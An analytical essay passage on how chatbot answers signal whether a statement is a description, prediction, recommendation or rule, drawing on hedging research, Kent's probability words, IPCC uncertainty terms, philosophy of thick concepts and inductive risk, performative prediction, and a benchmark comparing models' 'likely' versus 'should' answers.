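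Labels can also be tedious. Nobody needs the word "description" beside "Your landlord has kept the deposit", and a reader who skips twenty useless labels may skip the one that matters. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had a similar worry about the word "possible". He wanted analysts to save it for important events whose odds they could not estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. He warned that readers would pay less attention to the word if analysts often used it for trivial events.

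The case for careful wording assumes that writers pick the right words and that readers understand them as intended. Research on hedges and probability words gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Hedging the content and hedging the commitment

George Lakoff, the linguist who brought the term "hedge" into the study of language, used it in *Hedges* (1973) for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He started from the idea that many categories have no sharp boundary. People rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins. Lakoff let a sentence such as "A chicken is a bird" be true to some degree between 0 and 1, and treated hedges as operations on that degree. By his rough figures for American men, someone 5'9" is tall to degree 0.55 but very tall only to degree 0.2. "Sort of" raises the degree of truth for middling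 cases and lowers it for clear ones. "A chicken is sort of a bird" is therefore true or nearly so, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because robins are clearly birds.

Other hedges select which criteria count. Lakoff judged "Richard Nixon is technically a Quaker" true and "Strictly speaking, Richard Nixon is a Quaker" false, on the grounds that Nixon met the definition but did not have the religious and ethical views typical of Quakers.

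Speakers can apply these hedges to claim types too. "Technically it's a requirement" suggests a rule that exists on paper but that nobody enforces. "It's more of a guideline than a rule" places something between a recommendation and a mandate. Someone applying a scheme with four labels would have to force each remark into one of them. Ordinary wording can preserve these distinctions, which would help a tenant dealing with a half-enforced rule.

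Lakoff's hedges mostly change the content of a claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors in a children's intensive-care unit, who were often uncertain about the medicine itself and hedged constantly. Rowland (1995), in *Hedges in Mathematics Talk*, sets out the distinction that came from that work. One of the doctors said that some evidence "makes me think that it might be a little risky". "A little" is inside the claim and makes the risk itself vaguer. Prince and colleagues call such words approximators. "Makes me think that" stands outside the claim and weakens only the speaker's commitment to it, which makes it a shield. Each group has two subtypes, shown here with invented examples from the deposit dispute:

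| Hedge | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounder (approximator) | makes a quantity less exact | "The landlord has **about** 30 days." |
| Adaptor (approximator) | loosens a noun, verb or adjective | "The wall was **somewhat** damaged." |
| Plausibility shield | shows the speaker's own doubt | "**I think** the landlord has 30 days." |
| Attribution shield | passes the claim to someone else | "**According to the statute**, the landlord has 30 days." |

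Only the attribution shield does much to show what type of claim is being made, because it identifies a rule and its source. The rounder could do harm, because a statutory deadline is exact and a tenant who believes it is "about 30 days" may wait too long.

It can also be hard to tell from the wording whether a hedge means that a quantity is approximate or that the speaker is unsure. Rowland asked pairs of children how many ways there are to make a given total by adding two numbers. For a total of 100, one girl, Frances, guessed fifty, but her partner Ishka would say only "it's around fifty basically". The answer was exactly fifty, since the girls were counting 40 + 60 and 60 + 40 as one way. "Around" has the form of a rounder, but Rowland argues that children often use such words to shield themselves against being wrong. Similarly, a tenant who reads "around 30 days" can't tell whether the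 period varies or the chatbot was unsure of a fixed number.

### Caution and courtesy

Written hedges raise the same difficulty. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, counted them in 56 research articles from eight disciplines and found an average of 14.6 per 1,000 words, with 20 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Hyland gives three reasons for hedging. A biologist may write "may cause" because the evidence supports only that much. Writers also hedge to limit the damage if they are later proved wrong, and out of courtesy, since a flat assertion treats expert readers as people with nothing to contribute. Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to tell which of these motives explains a particular hedge.

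The amount of hedging depends on the audience as well as the evidence. Hyland compared texts within three disciplines and found hedges almost three times as common in articles as in university textbooks, whose writers mostly present claims as accepted knowledge and do not need to win over rival experts. Fewer hedges therefore don't necessarily mean better evidence. The meaning of a phrase can also vary by genre. "We suggest" is partly a form of politeness in a marketing article, but in a GRADE guideline it is defined to mean a weak recommendation.

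Polite wording does more damage when the sentence is about what somebody should do. Suppose a ward manager tells a new nurse, "You might want to wash your hands before you touch that." The nurse will take this as an instruction because of the manager's position and the hospital's rules. If the dispute service's chatbot outputs "You might want to upload your tenancy agreement before Friday," the meaning is less clear. Uploading may be optional, or the service may be unsure whether it needs the document. The service might also close incomplete cases on Friday, with the chatbot's wording sounding friendly only because somebody designed it to be pleasant. The tenant has no manager in front of them to help them tell which is meant.

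On van Elswyk's account, a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true. A hedge cancels that signal and entitles the hearer only to a more tentative attitude. This is useful when the speaker is unsure, and van Elswyk argues that hedging persists because it warns hearers of that uncertainty. But speakers who hedge for other reasons deprive their hearers of grounds for a firmer belief. Van Elswyk is writing about statements, not instructions, but the loss seems much the same here. A service that has the rule on file but says "you might want to" tells the tenant less than it could.

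Disclaimers don't solve this problem. Van Elswyk distinguishes hedges from openings such as "Don't hold me to this, but", which speakers use to try to reduce their responsibility without weakening the claim. A standing notice that a chatbot's answers are not legal advice seems to work the same way. It may limit what the provider is responsible for, but it doesn't help the tenant work out whether the 30 days is a rule or a habit.

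Supporters of careful wording can fairly reply that politeness does not require hedging. "Please upload your tenancy agreement by Friday, because we close cases that don't have one" is courteous and hard to mistake for a recommendation. The service needs a drafting rule: never hedge a requirement to be polite, and state what happens if the reader ignores it. A model may not be able to follow that rule, since it has to recognise a requirement before it can decide how to phrase it.

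### Kent and the odds of a "serious possibility"

Careful writers can also disagree about their own words without noticing. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence. One had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest something in between.

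Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table. Their original draft matched eleven expressions to odds, but they decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions, and cut it to five:

| Expression | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
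| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

By this table, the board had used a single phrase for everything from "probably not" to "probable".

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he calls the poets, resisted the table. They thought that a writer on speculative matters could hope to convey only the general idea, and they wanted to keep loose expressions such as "may well". Kent disliked this attitude but conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however hard the writer works at it. He also came to think that a glossary at the back of every estimate was impractical. Sticking to five expressions would have cramped the prose, synonyms such as "we believe" kept gaining acceptance, and nobody would tell a CIA director that he had added a phrase that was not on the list. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative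 Expressions*, surveyed usage at around the same time and found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Even so, agencies now routinely include a glossary in their estimates, according to the CIA's *Review War and Chance*.

Kent's experience is evidence against relying on skilled writers to be clear without help. But his remedy, a table of odds, only clarifies how strong a claim is. The Yugoslavia sentence contains the word "should", so it could be a forecast of an attack or advice to prepare for one, and the table wouldn't show which one was meant.

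### The IPCC's scale

The best evidence on how readers interpret words with defined meanings comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns a probability range to each of seven expressions and includes the full table in its reports. "Very likely", for example, means a chance above 90%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois thirteen sentences from an IPCC report, with a few changes. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, while others could also open the IPCC's table defining the probability words whenever they liked. The rest saw a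 numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

Without ranges in the text, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. With them, the figure was 41%. The median estimates moved as follows:

| Expression | IPCC definition | Median without a printed range | Median with a printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
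| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Among readers who weren't shown numerical ranges, adding "very" to "unlikely" did not change the median estimate. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70% in a sentence about past temperatures, which the IPCC can hardly have intended. Half the readers who were shown "below 10%" or a narrower range still put "very unlikely" at 17% or more. The test sentences may be partly to blame. To balance the design, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some of them with double negatives that are hard for anyone to follow, such as "very unlikely that" heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

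Access to the table made much less difference. If we leave out the phrase "more likely than not", which was not in the IPCC's guidelines, readers with the table gave ranges fully within the definitions 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for readers without guidance. This fits a remark in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) that people often ignore numerical guidelines that merely accompany a text. That paper describes an experiment with 924 people on the similar scale in the US intelligence directive ICD 203.

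A much larger study had the same outcome. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought interpretations closer to the definitions, helped readers tell the terms apart, and made the terms' meanings more alike across languages. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that, even with the figures in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu attributed this to some people being unable to entirely suppress their own views about how likely the events were. If so, neither careful wording nor labels will close the gap completely.

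Budescu also suggested changing the definitions to fit how readers already understand the words. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the four words meant to them in daily life and drew new boundaries from the answers. When they rescored the Australian and British responses against these boundaries, about 40% were consistent, compared with 26% under the IPCC's. A company defining its chatbot's vocabulary could likewise start with what its users already take "should" to mean.

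Both sides can use these results. Careful words failed on their own, even when a table defined them, which counts against relying on wording alone. Adding a few characters within the sentence helped, and whether "very likely (greater than 90%)" counts as a label or as good wording is partly a matter of taste. A mandate could similarly name the rule where the requirement appears, as in "you must upload your tenancy agreement (rule 4 of this service)". The experiments are less informative about whether readers would find these additions tedious. The volunteers read thirteen sentences, with the important word highlighted, in a study that paid them $10, whereas a tenant skimming a chatbot's answer on a phone might treat the same brackets as clutter.

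### Hedges written by models

A chatbot's hedges are mostly everyday words, and readers take them loosely too. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, write answers to factual questions with different degrees of confidence in seven languages. About two thirds of the English expressions contained a term from an earlier list of hedges by Hyland. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to convey. On average their ranges were 22 points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. So a single reader may take one hedge to mean anything from, say, 40% to 63%, before any disagreement with other readers comes in. (Whether the hedge matches the model's own confidence is a separate question, for a later section.)

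Readings also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the expressions meant to convey the least confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to those meant to convey the most. Only seven to ten people judged the expressions in each language, and the model wrote separate expressions for each, so some of the variation may come from its phrasing rather than the readers. Still, a developer who tunes a chatbot's hedges on English speakers has little reason to assume that the translated versions will sound equally sure. The study covered only factual answers, so it doesn't show how speakers of these languages would interpret a hedged instruction such as "you might want to".

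## The case that the kinds cannot be cleanly separated

Labels and careful wording both depend on each statement having a single kind for the writer to show. Some philosophical arguments suggest that many statements don't. Suppose someone in a cold flat asks a chatbot whether to use the old gas boiler, and it answers "The boiler is safe." This is partly a description, since a gas engineer could test it. Every boiler carries some risk, though, so "safe" also implies that the risk is low enough to accept, which is a judgement about what people should put up with. As a reply to that question, the sentence is also close to advice to turn the heating on. Labelling it a description would hide the judgement and the advice, and labelling it a recommendation would hide the fact that an engineer can check it.

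If many important statements mix these kinds, single labels will often mislead. Four arguments suggest that many do, based on the meaning of words such as "safe", how much evidence a speaker needs, which facts a speaker chooses to present, and the effects of publishing a forecast.

### Words that describe and evaluate together

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for ideas such as cruelty and courage. He held that the facts determine whether a thick concept applies, and that when it does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that "selfish" usually criticises an act, but applies only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. "Bad" is a thin concept, because calling an act bad reveals almost nothing about what happened.

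Williams and Hilary Putnam thought that the description and the evaluation in a word like "lewd" can't be separated. John McDowell argued for a similar conclusion by imagining an outsider to a community's moral outlook. If "lewd" meant a neutral description plus disapproval, the outsider could learn the neutral part and then predict which new acts the community would call lewd, without understanding why anyone disapproved. McDowell doubted that this was possible. It is hard to say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

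Others, including R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, think the parts are separable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka show how this could be true even if McDowell is right about the outsider. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means roughly that it is good and that it has certain unspecified features that make any distribution that has them good. The description and the evaluation are distinct, but nobody can pick out the just distributions without a view about what makes them good. This reply preserves the distinction in theory but gives little help to someone who has to write labels. If "safe" works the same way, separating the description from the evaluation won't reveal which features of the boiler the speaker had in mind.

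Another view is that the evaluation comes from how people use these words, not from what they mean. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant even to say "Isolde isn't chaste", which would be odd if approval were part of what the sentence denies. But "cruel and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter found that ordinary speakers could cancel the evaluation in positive thick terms but not in negative ones. They attribute the difference to social norms about praise and criticism, so the result doesn't settle what the words mean.

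Even if Williams and Putnam are right, an evaluation is not a recommendation. "The landlord's letter was rude" criticises the letter, but the tenant may still have good reason to reply politely. The argument does show that the fourfold scheme has no separate category for evaluations. A writer can often avoid this problem by replacing the thick word. "The boiler passed a carbon monoxide test in March, and that is good enough for daily use" puts the fact and the judgement in separate clauses, so the reader can accept one without the other.

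### How much evidence is enough

The engineer's test could be wrong, so somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to rely on. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such decisions always involve values. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

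Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives an example that shows the arithmetic. A skater thinks it four times as likely that the ice on a lake will hold as that it will break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the expected result of trying the ice is 4 − 1 = 3, so the skater should go. If we change the example and make the soaking five times as bad, the result is 4 − 5 = −1, and the skater should stay on the bank. In general, it makes sense to act on a claim when

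*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *b* is the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and *c* is the cost if it is false. The threshold is 50% in Jeffrey's version and about 83% in the harsher one. The skater's 80% confidence passes the first and fails the second, although the ice is the same.

Jeffrey used this reasoning against Rudner. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so no single verdict on it could suit both the vet and the physician. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let each user weigh the consequences of being wrong. This policy is attractive for a chatbot, which answers people whose stakes differ widely and usually knows little about them.

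Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 80%, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that this was one of several difficulties that might be fatal to the probabilistic view. Another was that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving a probability for them.

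Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found a more concrete problem for Jeffrey in the research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Pathologists have counted the tumours on the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the counts differed each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they decided by majority vote.

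A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless rules, while calling none of them cancerous may leave the public exposed. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because at the two higher doses the livers had other visible damage that revealed the dose. Any probability calculated from the counts therefore depends on how the pathologists chose to classify borderline growths.

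Betz (2013) replies in *In defence of the value free ideal* that the scientists could have reported a range, with one result for the strict count and another for the lenient one. Douglas answers that someone must still judge whether the stated uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz treats the IPCC, the climate panel, as a model of good practice, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel does not escape the problem. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* concludes that Jeffrey's policy can work where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. Readers in experiments often misjudged the IPCC's probability words, which suggests that the condition about misunderstanding is hard to meet.

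Some philosophers reject Rudner's argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that it shows only that scientific knowledge is fallible, and that letting social values set the standard of evidence would encourage wishful thinking. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that at least those scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements. A chatbot that answers practical questions is more like these advisers than like a laboratory scientist.

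Whichever side is right, a value judgement about how much evidence to demand does not turn a description into a recommendation. "Dioxin raised the tumour rate in these rats" is true or false whatever the pathologists cared about. Douglas accepts that values have no direct place in the argument for what is true, and gives them a role only in deciding which errors to risk. In Anscombe's shopping example, the statement would still belong on the detective's list, and values would affect how carefully the detective checks before writing it down. The label "description" is therefore correct, though it does not mean that the statement is free of value judgements.

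### Choosing which facts to present

Correct descriptions can still push a reader towards a decision. Suppose the dispute service's chatbot tells the tenant that disputes take three months and that landlords win 40% of them (invented figures). If it leaves out that opening a dispute is free, some tenants will give up good claims, even though nobody advised them to.

Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* (2024) argues that value judgements enter even earlier, when people build the system. Zeiser separates prescriptive systems, which recommend an action, from descriptive ones, which only supply information. A program that classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous" is descriptive and leaves the patient and doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But its designers had to decide exactly what it should detect, which data to train it on and whether its results should meet some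 standard of fairness.

Zeiser illustrates this with commercial programs that classify faces by gender. They made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, largely because the training data was not representative. The obvious remedy is a more representative set of photographs, but deciding what counts as representative requires a view about which kinds of diversity matter. Someone who relies on such a tool may therefore act on value judgements they have never seen. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, because the decision no longer fully reflects the values of the person who made it.

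Human advisers face a similar problem. Scientists help choose which actions and outcomes policymakers consider, according to the abstract of a talk at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting in Australia. A chatbot does much the same when it compares writing to the landlord with opening a dispute but doesn't mention going to court.

This is a good reason not to treat a list of facts as neutral, but it does not show that the facts are really recommendations. A weather report leads people to take umbrellas without advising them to. Zeiser also relies on the distinction between describing and prescribing, and grants that descriptive systems avoid many of the problems of prescriptive ones. Labels apply to one sentence at a time, so every label in the chatbot's answer could be right and the tenant would still not know that a sentence was missing.

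### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions raise a different difficulty, because publishing one can affect whether it comes true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this effect can be intentional, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

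Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, which we can adapt to the deposit dispute. Suppose the service publishes the chance that a landlord will pay after receiving a letter. A forecast of 50% has no effect, and 70% of landlords pay. Higher forecasts encourage tenants to write firmer letters, so that

share who pay = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

The service starts by publishing 70% and then updates the forecast to match each new result:

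| Published forecast | Share of landlords who then pay |
|---|---|
| 70% | 74% |
| 74% | 74.8% |
| 74.8% | 74.96% |
| 75% | 75% |

With repeated updates, the forecast approaches 75%, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with this property performatively stable. The 75% forecast is correct partly because the service published it.

A service that aimed only for the best accuracy score would publish a forecast of about 83% instead of 75%. If we score each forecast by its squared error (counting payment as 1 and non-payment as 0), the average error at 75% is 0.188. When the service publishes 83%, about 77% of landlords pay and the average error falls to 0.183, the lowest it can get. The forecast is now too high, but it makes the landlords' behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. So even a forecaster with no opinion about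 what tenants should do can have an incentive to influence them.

The forecast is still a prediction, because the tenant can compare it with what landlords do. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true ones. The label "prediction" would be correct but would omit that the forecast affects the result, which the tenant might want to know.

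The case for mixed kinds is stronger when an organisation ties a prediction to an action. Zeiser mentions COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and does not explicitly recommend anything. If a hypothetical court rule required judges to detain everyone who scores above 7, a score of 8 would still be a prediction, but it would also determine what the judge must do. Without the rule, the same score would be one piece of evidence among others. As with Searle's umpire, the statement's effect depends on an institution, and the model that produces the score may have no information about the rule.

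Predictions can also become advice when they are about what experts would choose. Zeiser describes a neural network that uses past decisions to predict which treatment doctors would choose for a patient with breast cancer. It gives each treatment a probability, and its developers suggest that physicians can read these probabilities as recommendation scores. A score of 80% is a prediction that doctors would probably choose that treatment. It is good advice only if the doctors who made the past decisions chose well and their aims match this patient's.

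### Mixed cases and useless distinctions

The court's risk score shows that some statements are mixed or borderline. It doesn't follow that the distinction between the kinds is useless, because a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Lakoff's "tall" has no exact boundary, but it still separates most basketball players from most jockeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that it may be vague whether "honest" is purely descriptive, without suggesting that this makes "square" and "wrong" hard to tell apart.

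The arguments also do little to show that mandates can't be separated from the other kinds. Whether the dispute service requires a tenancy agreement is a matter of record, and inductive risk does not turn that requirement into a recommendation. Rules do sometimes contain thick words, as when a statute requires landlords to return deposits within a "reasonable" time, but people can disagree about what such a rule requires and still agree that it is a rule.

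These arguments don't establish how often a single label would mislead, which is an empirical question. A labelling scheme's errors would be tolerable if one answer in a thousand contained a statement like the court's score, but probably not if most answers about health or money did.

### Alternatives to a single label

Betz and Douglas disagree about whether science can be free of values, but both favour conditional statements. The earlier rewording of the tenant's advice, which began "If you want the money more than a good reference", has this form. Betz argues that an adviser who moves a value assumption into the "if" clause no longer asserts it. The conditional also includes the premise that Hume thought moral writers left out.

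This works well when the tenant has one or two clear aims. It helps less when the tenant wants the money, the reference and an end to the matter, and asked for advice because they couldn't weigh these against each other. The adviser also still has to choose which aims to mention and decide how much evidence justifies the advice.

A scheme could instead allow several labels on one statement. The court's score might be labelled "prediction; requires detention under the court's rule", and the judge would learn more from this than from either half alone. A second label is most useful when it refers to something definite, such as a written policy. If Rudner is right, a label such as "involves a value judgement" would apply to every description, so it would not help readers tell them apart.

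The remaining option is to disclose the values. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity required being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry. Zeiser wants people who use decision tools to be able to see the tools' values and either endorse or adjust them. Current methods of explaining a model's output help only partly. A heat map can show which area of a scan influenced a diagnosis, but not whether it was reasonable to rely on that area. For the tenant, a useful disclosure could be as short as "This answer assumes that missing a deadline would be worse for you than sending an unnecessary letter."

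## Whether models separate what is likely from what should be done

A label such as "prediction" helps only if the sentence it marks is a prediction. The chatbot's claim that the landlord will probably pay once the letter arrives may reflect how landlords behave, in which case the label is accurate and the only remaining problem is presentation. But if the claim reflects how a decent landlord would behave, the label presents a hope as a forecast, and the tenant may trust it more as a result. Careful wording has the same weakness, because "will probably" also makes the hope sound like a forecast.

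One way to find out would be to give models cases where the likely outcome may differ from the right one, and ask about the two outcomes separately.

### Who will be picked and who should be

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, did this with six models. Their Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark has 697 invented scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications who differ only in characteristics such as race, gender, age or social class. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation (deciding which posts a website removes). In one, a pharmacy chain compares two applicants, a white woman aged 18 to 30 and a Black woman aged 30 to 60, who have the same degree, licence and experience.

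Every model answered two questions about each pair. The first was who is likely to be picked in the real world. The second was who should be picked, and its prompt made the model the final decision-maker. Research has documented discrimination by employers, so a model could reasonably predict that the white applicant will get the interview and still treat the two applicants equally when deciding. The benchmark counts equal treatment as the right response to the "should" question, in line with US anti-discrimination law. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action might favour the disadvantaged candidate instead.

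The benchmark has three measures:

- **NER** (normative engagement rate): the share of "should" questions that get an equal answer, meaning the same outcome for both people or a refusal to choose between them.
- **NLR** (normative leakage rate): the share of "likely" questions that get an equal answer.
- **NDS** (normative–descriptive separation): the difference between them, NDS = NER − NLR.

A model that always treated the pair equally when deciding, and always distinguished between them when predicting, would have an NDS of +1. A model that treated the pair equally as often when predicting as when deciding would have an NDS of 0.

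The benchmark's vocabulary is confusing. The question it labels "descriptive" calls for a prediction, since it is about who will be picked. Its "calibration" means only that a model's answers change with the question, not that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

These are the results for hiring, with each model's average over all six areas in the last column:

| Model | NER in hiring | NLR in hiring | NDS in hiring | Average NDS |
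|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 | +0.12 | +0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.07 | +0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.89 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.14 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 15% of the "should" questions about hiring and 3% of the "likely" ones, so its NDS is 0.15 − 0.03 = +0.12. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, did so in 3% of the "should" questions and 10% of the "likely" ones, so its NDS is 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07.

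Other areas produced much larger differences. In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 gave both defendants the same sentence every time it was asked to decide, but predicted equal sentences in only 5% of cases. GPT-5.5 both chose and predicted equal sentences every time. Ordinary bias tests reveal little of this contrast, since all six models scored between 91% and 95% on BBQ, a widely used test.

Four of the six models usually answered the two questions differently, while the answers from Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5 barely differed on average. How much we can conclude from this depends on how the benchmark's questions are asked and the answers scored.

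### What the scores leave out

In hiring and housing, the "should" prompt ended with "You must select one candidate", but the "likely" prompt did not. A model could therefore score well on these scenarios only by disobeying the instruction. When Bhargava and colleagues removed it, every model's average rose. Claude Opus 4.6 went from +0.52 to +0.76, and GPT-5.5 from −0.14 to +0.02. The instruction is thus much of the reason for the low hiring scores in the table. Even without it, though, GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same answers to both questions.

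Forced choices also depended on the order of the candidates. The main runs always listed the candidate from the historically privileged group first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to favour that candidate in hiring. Its choices averaged +0.68 on a scale from −1 (always the disadvantaged candidate) to +1 (always the privileged one), but −0.91 when the order was reversed. The mean of the two is about −0.11, a slight lean towards the disadvantaged candidate, so the apparent prejudice was mostly a preference for whoever was listed first. All six models had this preference. Reversing the order changed the average NDS by at most 0.15 and didn't affect the models' ranking.

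Small changes of wording could matter more. Bhargava and colleagues tried deleting single words from a simplified version of the prompts. Deleting "should" had almost no effect, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. Deleting "likely" turned "In the real world, what outcome is each applicant most likely to get?" into a question about what each applicant gets. GPT-OSS 120B's average then fell from 0.51 to 0.06, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.83 to 0.55. Without that word, models more often treated the candidates equally, as if asked what each deserved. This part of the study used only 20 scenarios per area, but it is probably the closest to how people use chatbots, since a tenant who types "what happens with my deposit now?" has not indicated whether they want a forecast or a ruling.

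It is also unclear whether an equal answer to the "likely" question is a mistake. The benchmark counts every such answer as leakage, whatever the reason for it, and even counts a refusal to guess. Discrimination may make one applicant somewhat more likely to get an interview, but it doesn't determine the outcome for a particular pair. GPT-5.5's equal answers to all 150 hiring predictions could come from applying a moral standard to a factual question or from sensible caution.

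The benchmark also cannot test whether a prediction is correct, because nobody ever made the hiring decisions it describes. In education, when Claude Opus 4.6 did predict different outcomes, it usually predicted that the disadvantaged applicant would do better. These predictions count as good separation in the score, whether or not they are correct.

The score can also underestimate separation. In 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one candidate when predicting and the other when deciding. In a case about a technician's job, for example, it predicted that the privileged candidate would get the interview, citing discrimination, but selected the other candidate. Such pairs add nothing to the NDS because neither answer is an equal answer.

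The benchmark covers only predictions and decisions, and decisions are not quite recommendations because nobody is free to reject them. Models also give only one kind of answer at a time, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still confuse the two within a paragraph, or change a finding into advice when summarising a document.

### Numbers that drift towards an ideal

The effect of deleting "likely" suggests that models may mix facts with ideals when a question leaves room for both. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, argue that this happens whenever a model picks one of many possible answers. They say the answer has a descriptive component, which reflects what is statistically normal, and a prescriptive component, which pulls it towards an ideal.

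The idea comes from psychology. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces results from a study of people by Bear and colleagues. People put the average amount of television a person watches at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63. When they had to give the first number that came to mind, the mean was 2.87, between the two.

To see whether a model does the same, the 2024 version used a hobby that GPT-4 could not have read about, "glubbing". The experiment had four steps:

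1. The researchers drew 100 weekly glubbing times from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 45 hours and a standard deviation of 10.
2. They gave each time a grade from A+ to D−. In one version more glubbing was healthy and long hours earned the best grades, and in another it was unhealthy and short hours did.
3. They put all the times and grades in the prompt and asked for the first number of glubbing hours that came to mind, 100 times per version.
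4. In separate runs they asked for the average instead.

The first numbers averaged 46.7 hours when more was better and 36.5 when less was better, although the list had the same mean in both versions. There was no significant shift without grades or with random ones. The shift was less than 2 hours upwards but more than 8 downwards, and the theory doesn't obviously explain the difference.

When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave answers close to the true figure whether the grades favored high or low values. The model could therefore report the average, and the ideal affected its answer only when the prompt asked for a number without specifying the average. This resembles the benchmark result, in which predictions differed more from decisions when the prompt explicitly said "most likely".

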